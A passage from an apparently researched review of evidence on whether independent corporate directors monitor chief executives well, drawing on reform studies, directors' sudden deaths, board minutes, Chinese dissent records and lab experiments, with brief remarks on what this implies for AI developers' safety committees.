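If most recorded ties are only acquaintanceships, these studies will understate the effect of close friendship. Suppose having a close friend of the chief executive on the board lowers a company's value by 8%, but only one recorded tie in four is a close friendship and the others have no effect. A recorded tie would then lower value by 2% on average. Friendships that appear in no biography would shrink the measured difference further, because researchers would put those directors in the unconnected group.

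Other errors could exaggerate the effect. Prominent people have longer biographies, so researchers find more matches for them, and Lee notes that BoardEx is more likely to lack information on people at smaller companies. At banks that took government money in the 2008 financial crisis, 38.6% of independent directors had a tie to the chief executive, compared with 13.6% across the industry. Fracassi and Tate call this "merely suggestive", and some of the gap may exist only because the directors of the largest banks are better documented. Researchers who work from biographies also can't specify how close a friendship is, as experimenters can, or ask about a particular one, as judges can.

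## Evidence from rule changes and from directors' deaths

The US reforms of 2002 and 2003 created a natural experiment because they forced some companies to appoint more independent directors, while others already had enough. Directors' sudden deaths created another.

### Comparing companies that had to change with companies that did not

Independent directors held a majority of seats at about 76% of large and mid-sized US companies in 2000 and at 94% in 2005, according to Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007), in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* Most researchers who study this change make a difference-in-differences comparison. They measure how much something changed at the companies that had to alter their boards, then subtract the change over the same years at the companies that already complied. Here is an invented example, which counts forced dismissals per 100 chief executives after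 a bad year:

| | Before the rules | After the rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that had to change | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| Companies that already complied | 5 | 6 | +1 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is 2 extra dismissals (3 minus 1). The companies that had to change had three extra dismissals, but one of them probably reflects something that affected every company, such as investors' anger after Enron. A before-and-after comparison of those companies alone would give an estimate of 3, and a comparison of the two groups using only the years after the rules would show no difference.

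This is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rules, and they already differed before the rules took effect. *Board Structure and Monitoring* (Guo and Masulis, 2013) found that companies without an independent majority were on average smaller, with more room to grow and more volatile share prices. If their boards were already catching up with the rest, researchers could mistake that trend for an effect of the rules. Guo and Masulis therefore matched each affected company with compliant companies in the same industry that had a similar estimated likelihood of falling short of the new rules, based on characteristics such as size and the chief executive's tenure. Matching removes only the differences that researchers can observe.

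The comparison could also miss a real effect. Some companies that already complied added independent directors anyway because investors wanted them to, which narrows the gap between the groups.

### Outsiders who can and cannot learn about the company

Duchin and colleagues asked whether independent directors are more useful at companies that outsiders can easily understand. In their model, C is what it costs an outside director to become informed. Δ(C) is the company's value when outsiders control the board, minus its value when insiders do. Δ(C) falls as C rises and reaches zero at C*. Shareholders want outsiders in control whenever C is below C*. But the chief executive also gets a private benefit, α, from an insider board, so accepts outside control only if Δ(C) is greater than α.

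Suppose Δ(C) is 5 − C and α is 3. The chief executive accepts outside control when C is below 2, while shareholders want it when C is below 5. A rule that imposes outside control on every company makes no difference where C is below 2, helps where C is between 2 and 5, and hurts where C is above 5.

Duchin and colleagues measured C using financial analysts' earnings forecasts. They treated a company as hard to understand if few analysts followed it, if the average forecast was far from the actual earnings, or if the analysts disagreed widely. They combined the three measures into an index from 1 (easy to understand) to 3 (hard).

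They then looked at which companies had not met the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's requirement for a fully independent audit committee in 2000, two years before it became law. These were 36% of the sample, and by 2005 they had raised their share of outside directors by about 11 percentage points more than the others. Duchin and colleagues used only this part of the change in boards to estimate the effect of 10 more points of outside directors between 2000 and 2005:

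| Cost of information | Return on assets | Tobin's q |
|---|---|---|
| Low (index of 1) | 2.9 points higher | 19% higher |
| High (index of 3) | 3.9 points lower | 31% lower |

On average, adding outsiders neither helped nor hurt. The figures imply that the effect on return on assets turned negative at an index of about 1.85, a little below the middle of the scale. If this is right, many earlier researchers may have found no relation between independence and profits because they averaged companies that gained with companies that lost. The figures come from a draft, but the published version, *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010), reports the same pattern.

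The estimated effects are implausibly large. A ten-point increase in the share of outsiders means replacing one insider on a ten-seat board, which seems unlikely to lower a company's Tobin's q by nearly a third. The draft also estimates that gaining an outside majority lowered return on assets by 17 percentage points at companies that were hard to understand, when the average company's return was about 15%. This estimate may be so large partly because affected companies were only 25 percentage points more likely than others to gain an outside majority. The method attributes the whole difference between the groups to that quarter of companies, so it also multiplies any unrelated difference by about four.

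The period is also a problem because it began as technology shares were collapsing. The draft's main equation includes the cost of information only in combination with the change in the board, so if companies that analysts found hard to predict did badly in those years for other reasons, some of their losses could look like harm done by outside directors.

The direction of the result is more credible than its size. Duchin and colleagues found the same pattern with each of their three measures of how hard it is for outsiders to get information about a company. The pattern also fits Faleye's finding that boards with only one insider did the most damage where outsiders found the business hard to assess.

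If the affected companies had kept so many insiders because outsiders would have been poorly informed, they should have been harder to understand than the rest. In their data, these companies were slightly easier to understand on all three measures, though the differences were not significant. Some of them probably kept insiders for the chief executive's benefit. Companies in general also came to fit their boards less closely to their circumstances. In 1996, the share of independent directors was 6.9 percentage points lower at companies that were hard to understand than at those that were easy to understand. By 2005, the gap was only 2.0 points.

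### The dispute over pay

Chhaochharia and Grinstein reported in 2009 that chief executives' pay fell by about 17% more at companies that had lacked a majority of independent directors than at companies that already had one. This looked like good evidence that independent directors restrain pay.

Guthrie, Sokolowsky and Wan (2010), in *CEO Compensation and Board Structure Revisited*, repeated the analysis with the same data and found that most of the fall came from two of the 865 companies. Pressure from independent directors did not cause the pay cut at either company. At Apple, Steve Jobs's pay went from $600 million in 2000, nearly all of it in share options, to $1 a year in 2004 and 2005. The options turned out to be worthless, but the shares he held gained $465 million between 2003 and 2005. At Fossil, a watch company, the chief executive, Kosta Kartsotis, who owned about 30% of the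 company with his brother, asked for his own pay to be cut from $255,000 to almost nothing.

Two companies can matter this much because researchers usually study pay in logarithms, so a 17% cut counts the same at any company. On that scale, a fall from $600 million to $1 is more than a hundred times as large as a 17% cut. When Guthrie and colleagues dropped Apple and Fossil, which supplied 12 of the 5,190 yearly observations, the estimated effect shrank by 74% and was no longer statistically significant. The remaining fall of roughly 4% could easily be due to chance.

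They also found that chief executives' pay rose at companies that had to make their pay committees fully independent. In the published version, Guthrie and colleagues (2012) report that this rise was largest where shareholders were well placed to monitor the company, for example because a big investor sat on the board, so lax directors are an unlikely explanation. Hermalin and Weisbach argue that chief executives want more pay when their jobs are less secure, which might explain the rise. But Guo and Masulis found that the rule on pay committees had no significant effect on how strongly dismissals depended on performance.

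*Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes* (Kay and Vojtech, 2015) used a different database that covered many more small companies. It counted a company as affected if it had to make at least two of four changes: an independent majority on the board, an independent audit committee, an independent pay committee and an independent nominating committee. It found no fall in chief executives' pay at these companies compared with others. The evidence that the reforms lowered pay is now very weak.

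### Dismissals after poor results

The evidence that the reforms improved monitoring is much better for dismissals. Guo and Masulis followed 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009 and estimated an equation whose main parts are:

Y = β(T × P) + γ(T × R) + δ(T × P × R) + other factors

Y is 1 if the company forces out its chief executive in the following year and 0 otherwise. T is 1 for companies that did not comply in 2001, P is 1 from 2005 onwards, and R is the company's performance. The coefficient that matters is δ, which is negative if, after the rules, the link between poor performance and forced departure strengthened more at the affected companies than at those that already complied.

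The estimate of δ was negative and significant. Guo and Masulis illustrate its size with a company whose share return falls from the 75th percentile to the 25th. Before the rules, such a fall raised the chance of a forced dismissal by 1.5 percentage points at companies without an independent majority. The rules added 2.4 points to that increase. Their effect was larger at companies that had been further from an independent majority, as one would expect if the new directors were responsible.

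Guo and Masulis found a similar effect for the nominating committee. They could separate it from the effect of an independent majority because many companies already had an independent majority but not a fully independent nominating committee. Most earlier researchers could not have done so, because 95% of the companies without an independent majority also lacked a fully independent nominating committee. At companies that had to make the committee independent, the same drop in share returns raised the chance of dismissal by 1.7 percentage points before the rules, and the rules added 2.0 points to that effect. The increase was greater where the chief executive had sat on the committee.

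Making audit and pay committees independent had no significant effect on dismissals. Guo and Masulis had expected little from these changes, because neither committee decides who runs the company or who sits on the board. The result makes it less likely that the affected companies were simply becoming better governed in every way.

Coles and colleagues, who used the same rules, could still be right that co-opted directors are weak monitors, because even weak monitors may be tougher than the insiders they replaced.

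Other findings are less favorable. Kay and Vojtech found that affected companies did not dismiss chief executives at a faster rate than others. This is compatible with the results of Guo and Masulis, who studied how strongly dismissals depended on performance, because a board could dismiss more chief executives after bad years and fewer after good ones. But Dah and Hurst (2016), in *Board composition, CEO turnover and firm value*, contradict Guo and Masulis. They report that after the reforms, boards dominated by independent directors were less likely to remove a chief executive for poor performance. They also found that turnover fell overall, but the reforms may not be the cause, since many things changed for every company after 2002. Guo and Masulis compared affected companies with compliant ones for this reason.

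### How companies adapted

Companies could obey the new rules and still limit how much they changed, most easily by reclassifying a director as independent. Donald Bowen, whose study appears in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?*, noticed that the rules' definition of independence allowed this for some directors. For example, a former executive who left more than three years ago can pass the NYSE's test. The board then becomes more independent on paper, though the director's relationship with the chief executive hasn't changed.

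Bowen compared companies that complied by relabelling directors with companies that had to replace them. He argues that chance largely decided which companies could relabel. The companies that relabelled performed significantly better afterwards, and the share of their investment that went to research and acquisitions was 28.3% higher. In his view, the other companies lost insiders who knew the business, and their new directors found risky research hard to judge. Some of this disadvantage may have been temporary, since new directors need time to learn. His result is compatible with Guo and Masulis's finding about dismissals, because a board can become both more willing to dismiss the chief executive and worse at choosing projects.

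Other companies replaced insiders with people the chief executive knew. Wintoki and Xi, in *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance*, studied 2,034 companies, of which 424 lacked an independent majority in 2003. They called an independent director friendly if the director and the chief executive had belonged to the same company, university, club or other organization at the same time. At the companies that had to change, the share of independent directors who were friendly rose from about 6% in 2000 to more than 12% in 2010. At the companies that already had an independent majority, it stayed at about 9%.

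Most of the new directors were still strangers to the chief executive. If a board went from four independent directors to six, and the share of them who were friendly rose from 6% to 12%, the average number of friendly directors would rise from 0.24 to 0.72. That increase of 0.48 is about a quarter of the two added seats.

The increase was greatest at small, young companies that few analysts followed. Because these companies' profits did not fall, Wintoki and Xi think they were protecting themselves from a rule that did not suit them. Companies with few potential directors nearby should have had the most trouble recruiting, but they did not add more friendly directors than others. This counts against the simpler explanation that companies in a hurry recruit people they already know. Chief executives were also more likely than search firms or other sources to nominate friendly directors.

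Monitoring may have weakened even though profits held steady. Among the companies that were hardest for outsiders to monitor, Wintoki and Xi also found that those with more friendly directors paid the chief executive more in cash and based dismissals less on performance. Shareholders may have accepted weaker monitoring in exchange for better advice, or they may have had no say.

Kim and Lu (2015), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, studied the managers just below the chief executive. These managers can tell the board things the chief executive would rather keep quiet, but they may be less willing to do so if they owe the chief executive their jobs. Kim and Lu measured the share of the four highest-paid other executives who had risen to that position under the current chief executive. This share increased at companies that had to make their boards independent,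 and the newly appointed executives were more likely to have known the chief executive beforehand. Most of those who dropped out of the top four stayed with the company, so it kept their knowledge.

The increase appeared only at companies where the chief executive's social ties to independent directors had not grown. It looks as though chief executives who could not get a friendlier board surrounded themselves with friendlier executives. To check whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's other requirements had caused the increase, Kim and Lu examined companies with a controlling shareholder, which had to follow the Act but were exempt from the rule on independent majorities. The results supported their explanation.

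These closer ties among executives were associated with better performance at companies that outsiders found hard to understand, but not at those that were easy to understand. A close team may work well at a company that outsiders can't follow, but at one they could monitor, its main effect may be to keep them from doing so. A count of independent directors doesn't measure these ties or the influence that chief executives gained by also chairing the board.

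Kay and Vojtech also found that the affected companies' debt rose by about 1 percentage point compared with other companies, while their chief executives' shareholdings fell by 0.7 points. Lenders may have charged less because they trusted the new boards. The extra debt disciplined managers, who had to find the cash for interest payments, but the smaller shareholdings gave chief executives less to lose from a fall in the share price. Kay and Vojtech conclude that the companies rearranged their controls on management without strengthening them overall, which would explain why their shares did not beat the market.

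Not every response worked against the new directors. Armstrong, Core and Guay (2012), in *When Do Independent Directors Improve Firms' Information Environments?*, studied 1,892 companies, about 30% of which had lacked an independent majority. Dealers widen the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell a company's shares when they fear that the other trader knows more than they do. One of the study's measures, the part of the gap that reflects this fear, generally shrank after companies had to add independent directors. Managers also published earnings forecasts more often and made them more precise.

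This weakens an assumption made by Duchin and colleagues, who treated the difficulty of getting information about a company as fixed. If independent directors can get managers to disclose more, a company that is hard to understand may become easier to understand once those directors arrive. However, forecasts became less frequent and less precise where management was entrenched, for instance because the chief executive had been in office when many of the independent directors joined. Directors may thus have had the most trouble getting information at the companies that most needed monitoring.

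### Share prices after a director's sudden death

In *The value of independent directors*, Nguyen and Nielsen (2010) used directors' unexpected deaths to estimate what independent directors are worth to shareholders. If a director is valuable, the share price should fall when investors learn of the death.

The death has to be a surprise, because investors may already have allowed for the loss of a director who has been ill for months. For their earlier draft, Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen (2008) searched newspapers and company filings for every report of a director's death, found 698 deaths, and kept 270 that were sudden, such as heart attacks, strokes and accidents. They excluded deaths from cancer or after surgery, and any case in which one source called the death sudden and another mentioned an illness.

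The final study covered 229 sudden deaths between 1994 and 2007, including those of 108 independent directors, according to a summary by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2011). The share price fell by 0.85% on average when an independent director died, a loss of about $35 million at a company of average size. In the earlier draft, share prices did not react significantly to the deaths of insiders or of outsiders with business or family ties to the company.

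Investors seem to have distinguished between independent directors too. The share price did 1.8 percentage points better after the death of a director appointed under the current chief executive than after the death of one appointed earlier. If half of the independent directors were in each group, an average fall of 0.85% would mean that prices rose by 0.05% after deaths in the first group and fell by 1.75% after deaths in the second. On that assumption, investors thought a director who had joined under the current chief executive was worth almost nothing to them. Coles and colleagues reached a similar view of such directors from different evidence, data on pay and dismissals.

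The price also did 0.16 points better for every year the director had served. Nguyen and Nielsen interpret this as a sign that directors become less independent over time. The result fits less well with the idea that the best monitors are directors who joined the board before the chief executive took office, since many of them have served for a long time. But a long-serving director may also have been close to retirement, in which case the company lost fewer years of service.

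The fall was larger when the director chaired the board, sat on the audit committee, or had held the deciding vote between insiders and outsiders, and when the board had few other outsiders. Some directors sat on several boards, so Nguyen and Nielsen could compare how different companies' shares reacted to the same person's death. Independence still had value in this comparison, which suggests that investors were not reacting only to the loss of an able adviser. Even so, the study can't separate the value of independent directors' monitoring from the value of their advice, and it measures what investors believed rather than what the directors did.

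Fogel, Ma and Morck (2021), in *Powerful Independent Directors*, found that share values fell significantly after the sudden deaths of powerful independent directors, meaning those unusually well connected in business, but not after the sudden deaths of other independent directors. Companies with more powerful independent directors also made fewer bad acquisitions and held their chief executives more accountable. Fogel and colleagues suggest that these directors are better informed and harder for executives to ignore. Wide business connections can therefore help a director monitor management, even if a tie to the chief executive does not.

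Fracassi and Tate also studied deaths and found that company values rose after directors with ties to the chief executive left. But they measured value over a much longer period, in which a death can change more than the board. McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, describes research from Rice University on 296 deaths of independent directors between 2002 and 2012. Companies made almost 4% fewer acquisitions after a death than companies that had not lost a director, and the researchers think the death may remind chief executives of their own mortality. If they are right, losing a monitor does not explain everything that changes in the following years. This problem affects the price change in the first few days less, though investors could in principle foresee the chief executive's reaction.

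### Reforms outside the United States

Britain acted earlier than the United States and less strictly. The Cadbury committee recommended in 1992 that boards should have at least three non-executive directors and that one person should not dominate the company as both chair and chief executive. Companies on the London Stock Exchange had to comply or explain why they did not. Guo and Masulis describe a 2002 study by Dahya and co-authors, who found that dismissals became more sensitive to performance at companies that adopted the recommendations. But companies had some choice about whether to comply, so those that did may already have wanted to be stricter.

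Korea's rules left companies less choice. After the financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, Korea required companies with assets above 2 trillion won (about $2 billion) to fill at least half their board seats with outside directors and to have an audit committee led by an outsider. Because smaller companies were exempt, researchers can compare companies above and below the threshold. Tobin's q rose at companies whose boards were at least half outsiders, and creating an audit committee seems to have helped as well. Korean boards had very few outside directors before the crisis, so the first ones may have made more difference there than additional ones did in the United States.

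In *Board reforms and firm value*, Fauver, Hung and colleagues (2017) used a difference-in-differences comparison across 41 countries and found that company values rose after board reforms. The gains came from requirements for independent boards and audit committees, not from splitting the roles of chair and chief executive. In their 2015 working paper, they had concluded that splitting the roles did help, so their finding that reforms raised company values is firmer than their account of which reforms did so.

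They also found that values rose more under comply-or-explain reforms than under strict rules. The model of Duchin and colleagues would predict this, because comply-or-explain reforms allow a company that outsiders cannot understand to keep its insiders if it explains why. However, countries chose their own reforms, and those that chose the flexible kind may have differed in other ways.

Japan is a counterexample. Morikawa compared listed companies, which rapidly added outside directors, with unlisted ones, and found that the added directors had no significant short-run effect on profitability or productivity. The listed companies also did not invest more or take more risks.

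### What a mandate changes, and for which companies

A rule that requires an independent majority changes nothing at a company that already has one, as nearly all large US companies now do. The studies of the US reforms therefore measure what happened when companies moved from a minority of independent directors to a majority. They can't show what would happen if a board went from 80% independent to 90%. Share prices fall more when a director with the deciding vote dies, which suggests that the seat that creates a majority is worth more than later seats.

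At companies that had to change, chief executives became more likely to lose their jobs after poor results. This is the best evidence so far that formally independent directors cause better monitoring of any kind. The effect of the nominating committee also suggests that regulators should care about who picks the directors as well as how many are independent. Profits, however, seem to have improved only where directors could find out what was going on. The companies where this was hardest were also the most likely to fill their new seats with the chief executive's acquaintances.

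For an AI safety committee, the relevant difficulty is learning about the models, whereas analysts' forecasts measure only how well outsiders understand a company's earnings. An AI developer with predictable revenue and many analysts would count as easy to understand in the data of Duchin and colleagues, even if its outside directors could not tell whether its newest model was safe. The greater openness that Armstrong and colleagues found was also toward investors, and a developer could publish better earnings forecasts without telling its safety committee anything new.

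## Evidence from board minutes, recorded votes, experiments and interviews

Researchers who study rule changes infer what directors did from dismissals, pay and share prices. A few others have gathered more direct evidence by reading board minutes, counting votes, giving directors hypothetical decisions, or interviewing them. They find that directors ask questions fairly often but very rarely vote against management.

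### Minutes from eleven Israeli companies

For *What do boards really do?* (2013), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach obtained the minutes of eleven companies in which the Israeli state held a large stake. The minutes covered one year at each company, between 2007 and 2009, and recorded what each person said at 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. Schwartz-Ziv sorted the 2,459 decisions and updates by subject and noted how the board responded to each.

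About 67% of these items were supervisory. Each item counts equally, so a routine approval has the same weight as a two-hour argument. The supervisory category also doesn't match monitoring well, because it includes approving the minutes of the last meeting but leaves out hiring and firing executives, which Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach classed as managerial. The 67% is therefore a poor measure of how closely the boards checked on their chief executives.

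How the boards handled proposals is more informative:

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| The board rejected the chief executive's proposal, fully or in part | 2.5% of decisions |
| The directors did not vote unanimously | 3.3% of decisions |
| The board had more than one option to choose from | 1% of decisions |
| The board asked for more information or an update | 8% of items |
| The board took an initiative, such as changing a proposal | 8.1% of items |
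| The board rejected a proposal, asked for information or took an initiative at least once | 63% of meetings |

A meeting covered about six items on average, and the boards did none of these things on four items out of five, so they were less active than the last figure suggests. They were least assertive on business matters, where they rejected only 1% of proposals, compared with 4.5% on personnel and benefits. At one company, the chief executive chose a new strategic partner and told the board about it as an update. Two meetings later, the directors voted only on the legal papers.

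The minutes show that directors often disagreed during the discussion, after which the minority voted with the majority. At two of the companies, the board thought the chief executive's proposed budget was much too large. One board made the chief executive rewrite it with large cuts. At the other company, the chief executive replied that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved the budget. A count of votes would record the second case as agreement, although the directors had objected before giving in.

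The minutes therefore support Walkling's point that directors settle their differences before the vote, but the minutes also show that directors sometimes do so by backing down.

The minutes also show that researchers can easily mistake a dismissal for a voluntary departure. Four of the eleven companies replaced or were replacing their chief executive during the year, and at least two of those departures looked voluntary but were not. In one case, the company's operating figures became so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the board. After many months, the directors agreed among themselves that they had the wrong person, and some of them said so to the chief executive, who found another job. The company publicly thanked the chief executive for a significant contribution. Four cases are too few to show how common such quiet exits are, but if independent boards are especially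 likely to arrange them, studies of dismissals understate how much these boards monitor.

The same case illustrates Faleye's worry about boards that rely on what the chief executive passes on, which applies equally to a safety committee.

Minutes are an imperfect record because companies can edit them. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach say that the minutes they studied were complete and that nobody had removed sensitive material. But the directors knew that someone was taking notes, and the minutes leave out private conversations between directors and the chief executive.

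The bigger doubt is whether these companies resemble others. Government ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 per meeting and whose reappointment did not depend on the company's performance. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. But these directors also had less to lose by objecting than an American director who earns more than $300,000 a year, and they still rarely voted no. The usual explanation for timid directors, that they owe their seats to the chief executive, fits these boards poorly because ministers filled the seats and the law kept the chief executive off the board.

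### Recorded votes in China

Most countries let companies keep directors' votes secret. Since 2004, Chinese regulators have required listed companies to disclose when an independent director dissents, along with the director's name and reasons. Dissent means voting against a proposal or abstaining. The regulators wanted investors to have early warning of trouble.

*Risk Perceptions, Board Networks, and Directors' Monitoring* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2022) covers 878,193 proposals at 3,728 Chinese companies between 2004 and 2019. Of these, 2,394, or 0.27%, drew any dissent. In the Israeli minutes, about 2.5% of decisions were not unanimous, roughly nine times the Chinese rate.

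The two sets of companies differ in many ways, but publicity probably explains part of this gap. An Israeli director could object without anyone outside the room finding out. In China, dissent almost always leads to an investigation by the regulator, and the company's shares fall by 1% to 2.6% on average, depending on the study. Directors and managers therefore have good reason to settle their disagreements before the vote. Khanna and Ma (2013), in a post on *Independent Directors’ Dissent on Boards*, suggest for this reason that China's rate of dissent is a lower bound on how often independent directors dissent.

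### Which directors dissent

*Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao) covers the 859 proposals between 2004 and 2012 on which at least one independent director dissented. About 5.9% of all independent directors dissented at least once in those years.

The main comparison uses the 721 proposals on which the independent directors split. It compares directors who voted on the same proposal at the same meeting, so neither the company's condition nor the proposal's quality can explain why one objected and another did not. This removes most of the endogeneity that affects studies of profits, but the comparison covers only boards that were already divided, where the average chance of dissenting was 34%.

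| Director | Chance of dissenting, compared with colleagues on the same proposal |
|---|---|
| Ten years older | About 3 percentage points lower |
| In the first of two permitted terms | About 5 points lower |
| More favorable or neutral press coverage (one standard deviation) | About 4 points higher |
| Has a social tie to the chair, chief executive or main owner | Lower |
| Runs or chairs another company | Lowest of any profession |
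| Lawyer | Highest of any profession |

Jiang and colleagues found that Chinese independent directors object more in their second term at a company than in their first. Directors may serve at most two three-year terms at a company, so they need management's goodwill to be reappointed in the first term but not in the second. Experience might also explain the difference, but the result held when the researchers controlled for how long each director had served in the industry.

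The result for social ties supports what other researchers had inferred from pay and company value. Jiang and colleagues recorded a tie if the two people came from the same city or province, had worked for the same employer, served in the same military unit, or graduated from the same university within three years of each other. Links to other boards, by contrast, may help directors to monitor. *Network centrality and dissent voting by directors on boards* argues that well-connected directors have better information and more reputation to protect, which would fit Fogel and colleagues' findings about powerful independent directors.

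When Jiang and colleagues compared different boards instead of directors on the same board, first-term directors were no longer less likely to dissent. Jiang and colleagues think this is because managers hold back doubtful proposals when they expect directors to object. If so, some directors who never vote no are still monitoring management, because the expectation that they would object keeps bad proposals from reaching them. This is the best evidence that rare dissent can be compatible with effective monitoring, though it is indirect.

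Dissent seldom blocked a proposal. Despite the objections, 92% of the proposals passed, since independent directors usually hold only about a third of the seats. Dissent worked mainly as a warning to people outside the company. After a dissent, newspapers wrote more about the company, banks lent it less, and regulators were more likely to punish it. Where votes stay secret, a minority of objectors can neither block a proposal nor warn outsiders.

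Chinese boards differ from American ones in ways that affect how these results apply elsewhere. Many of the companies have a controlling owner, often the state, so the independent directors' job is mostly to protect small shareholders from that owner. Only 14% of the independent directors are executives of other companies, compared with about half in the United States. These executives were the least likely to dissent, so American boards might be even more reluctant to dissent.

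### Loyalty to the chair who appointed them

Ma and Khanna (2013), in the working paper *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, tested whether directors hold back dissent out of loyalty to the person who appointed them, who in China is usually the board chair. They found that independent directors were more likely to dissent once the chair who had appointed them had left. The published version (2015) reports the same result. This is a more direct test of loyalty than co-option, which relies on start dates, because it measures whether directors' behavior changes when the relationship ends.

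Dissent was also concentrated in the 60 days before either the chair or the director left. These periods made up 4% of the average director's tenure but contained 27% of the dissent, so directors dissented about nine times as often in them as at other times. Even then, they usually gave mild, subjective reasons and rarely criticized management openly.

Ma and Khanna conclude that directors support the chair in return for the seat and stop when there is nothing left to exchange. But a director who loses an argument may resign because of it, so the dispute may cause the departure. A chair may also leave because the company is in trouble, which gives every director more to object to. Only the second problem affects the finding about chairs who had already left. Neither is likely to explain the difference between first and second terms, because a rule sets the term limit.

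Jiang and colleagues also say that Ma and Khanna used the joint opinions of a board's independent directors, which are not binding and don't show what each director thought. But Ma and Khanna describe their data as covering individual directors.

The two studies together suggest that directors hold back for more than one reason. A director who feared only losing the seat would have little reason to act differently under a new chair, who could also refuse to support reappointment. Gratitude to the old chair seems to better explain why directors act differently after that chair leaves. A single long term with no reappointment would remove the fear but not the gratitude.

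### What happens to directors who dissent

Dissent puts a director's current seat at risk. Jiang and colleagues found that 10.7% of dissenters left before the end of their term, compared with 7.1% of other independent directors. 44.6% of dissenters were reappointed, compared with 55.6% of the others.

Over the next three years, dissenters gained on average 0.15 more seats at other companies than colleagues who had sat on the same board. The gain was concentrated among directors who were little known or held no other seats. A first-term director who dissented was 11 percentage points less likely to be reappointed and 4 points more likely to leave early. By a rough calculation, that is a loss of up to 0.15 of a seat, about the same as the gain at other companies.

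A more certain benefit of dissenting was a lower risk of punishment. When regulators penalized a company, they also penalized about 44% of its independent directors, but dissenting on the matter reduced a director's chance of a penalty to about 31%.

Other researchers found no reward. Ma and Khanna report that dissenters were more likely to stop being directors altogether, at an estimated cost of more than 10% of their annual income. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* reports that vigilant directors in China lost more seats and gained no long-run reward. The studies define dissent differently and compare dissenters with different people, which may explain why their results differ. Any reward the market gives directors for standing up to management is too small to rely on.

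Fear of punishment seems to have a clearer effect. Ding and colleagues studied directors who had served on a board with somebody the regulator later punished for negligence. They excluded companies where a penalty had occurred, and votes involving directors who had been punished themselves. After the penalty, the connected directors became about twice as likely to vote against management, and the effect lasted for several years. The published version, *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, reports the same pattern. However, doubling the average rate of dissent would bring it to only about half of one percent of proposals.

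Tougher penalties can also drive directors away. Yang's *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* describes research showing that more directors resigned after China's new securities law sharply raised the fines for failing to detect false accounts. The increase was especially marked at companies more likely to have false accounts and among directors with more reputation to lose. Many of those who resigned had first dissented on a question about the accounts. *Jumping off the Sinking Ship*, from the business school CEIBS, describes a study in which early departures of independent directors often preceded a decline in performance. A company may therefore lose its most careful directors when it most needs them.

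### Outsiders' votes in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers decide who is independent, so the results don't depend on why a company chose its directors. In *Corporate board composition, protocols, and voting behavior* (Gillette, Noe and Rebello, 2003), participants voted as members of a board. Some played insiders, who knew which policy was best for the owners but had interests of their own. Others played outsiders, who shared the owners' interests but did not know which policy was best. The experimenters varied the make-up of the board and whether insiders were penalized when board members disagreed.

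Boards with a majority of outsiders usually adopted the policy that was best for the owners, even though the outsiders knew less than the insiders. Outsiders can learn from how the insiders vote. For example, three insiders might know that a project is bad but stand to gain from it personally, while four outsiders will approve it only if all three insiders do. An insider who expects the other two to vote honestly can't get the project through alone and would face the penalty for disagreeing, so that insider votes honestly too.

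In the researchers' model, this worked only with the penalty. But the penalty made little difference in the laboratory, so participants were not behaving quite as the theory assumed.

*Board structures around the world*, by Gillette, Noe and Rebello, reports a later experiment in which boards controlled by outsiders also chose well when they had only one insider, as most large American boards now do. Even insider-controlled boards often chose what was best for the owners. Two-tier boards, in which a separate group reviews the decision, more often avoided self-serving policies but frequently turned down good projects. An AI safety committee with a separate veto might likewise reject good models, although that may do much less harm than releasing a dangerous one.

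These experiments test only whether honest directors who know less than management can still protect the owners. They can't show that formally independent directors are good monitors, because the experimenters made the outsiders trustworthy. Participants also had no friendships or careers at stake.

### Disclosing a friendship

*Will Disclosure of Friendship Ties Between Directors and CEOs Yield Perverse Effects?* (Rose, Rose and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with 56 serving directors of US companies. According to Accounting Today's *Disclosure of CEO-Director Ties Not Always Beneficial*, the directors imagined sitting on the board of a biotech company whose profits would fall about $5 million short of analysts' forecast of $805 million. The chief executive would receive a bonus of 30% of base pay if profits reached $810 million, and more if they went higher.

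The only place left to save much money was the $40 million research budget. Each $1 million cut from it added one percentage point to the risk of losing ground to competitors. A cut of about $5 million would satisfy the analysts, but the chief executive needed a cut of about $10 million to earn a bonus.

Some directors read that they were not friends with the chief executive. The rest read that they were, and about half of these also read that they had disclosed the friendship to the board, management and shareholders.

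| What the directors read | Average cut to research | Share who cut $10 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| Not a friend | $3.53 million | 6% |
| Friend, not disclosed | $5.83 million | 28% |
| Friend, disclosed | $9.71 million | 62% |

Friendship made directors more generous to the chief executive, and disclosing the friendship increased the effect. The Conference Board's *There Are Risks in Having the CEO's Pals on the Board* (2014) reports the researchers' explanation that directors who had been open about the friendship felt morally free to act on it. In a second experiment, with MBA students, shareholders were also more likely to agree with the cuts when they knew about the friendship. Disclosure seems to have reassured them, although it is supposed to put shareholders on their guard.

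The percentages and averages fit small groups of 17, 18 and 21 directors, of whom 1, 5 and 13 respectively made the large cut. If three of those 13 had decided otherwise, the difference between the two groups of friends could easily have been due to chance. The evidence for an effect of friendship itself is stronger, since 18 of the 39 friends made the large cut, compared with 1 of the 17 other directors.

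The decisions were hypothetical, and it isn't obvious which way that biases the result. Directors may cut a hypothetical research budget more readily than a real one. But it is also easier to refuse a hypothetical friend than a real one, so real friendships could have a larger effect. The directors also decided alone, whereas on a real board a colleague might have objected.

A later experiment, *Director friendships with the CEO* (Norman, Rose and colleagues, 2022), tested directors of non-profit organizations and got a different result. Those who had never served on a company board did less to help a chief executive who was a friend than one who wasn't, and disclosing the friendship did not make them more lenient. Perhaps they worried more about appearing to favor a friend. Friendship evidently doesn't affect all directors in the same way, and disclosure may not always backfire. But the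 2014 result is a good reason not to assume that disclosing a friendship makes it harmless.

### What directors say about their work

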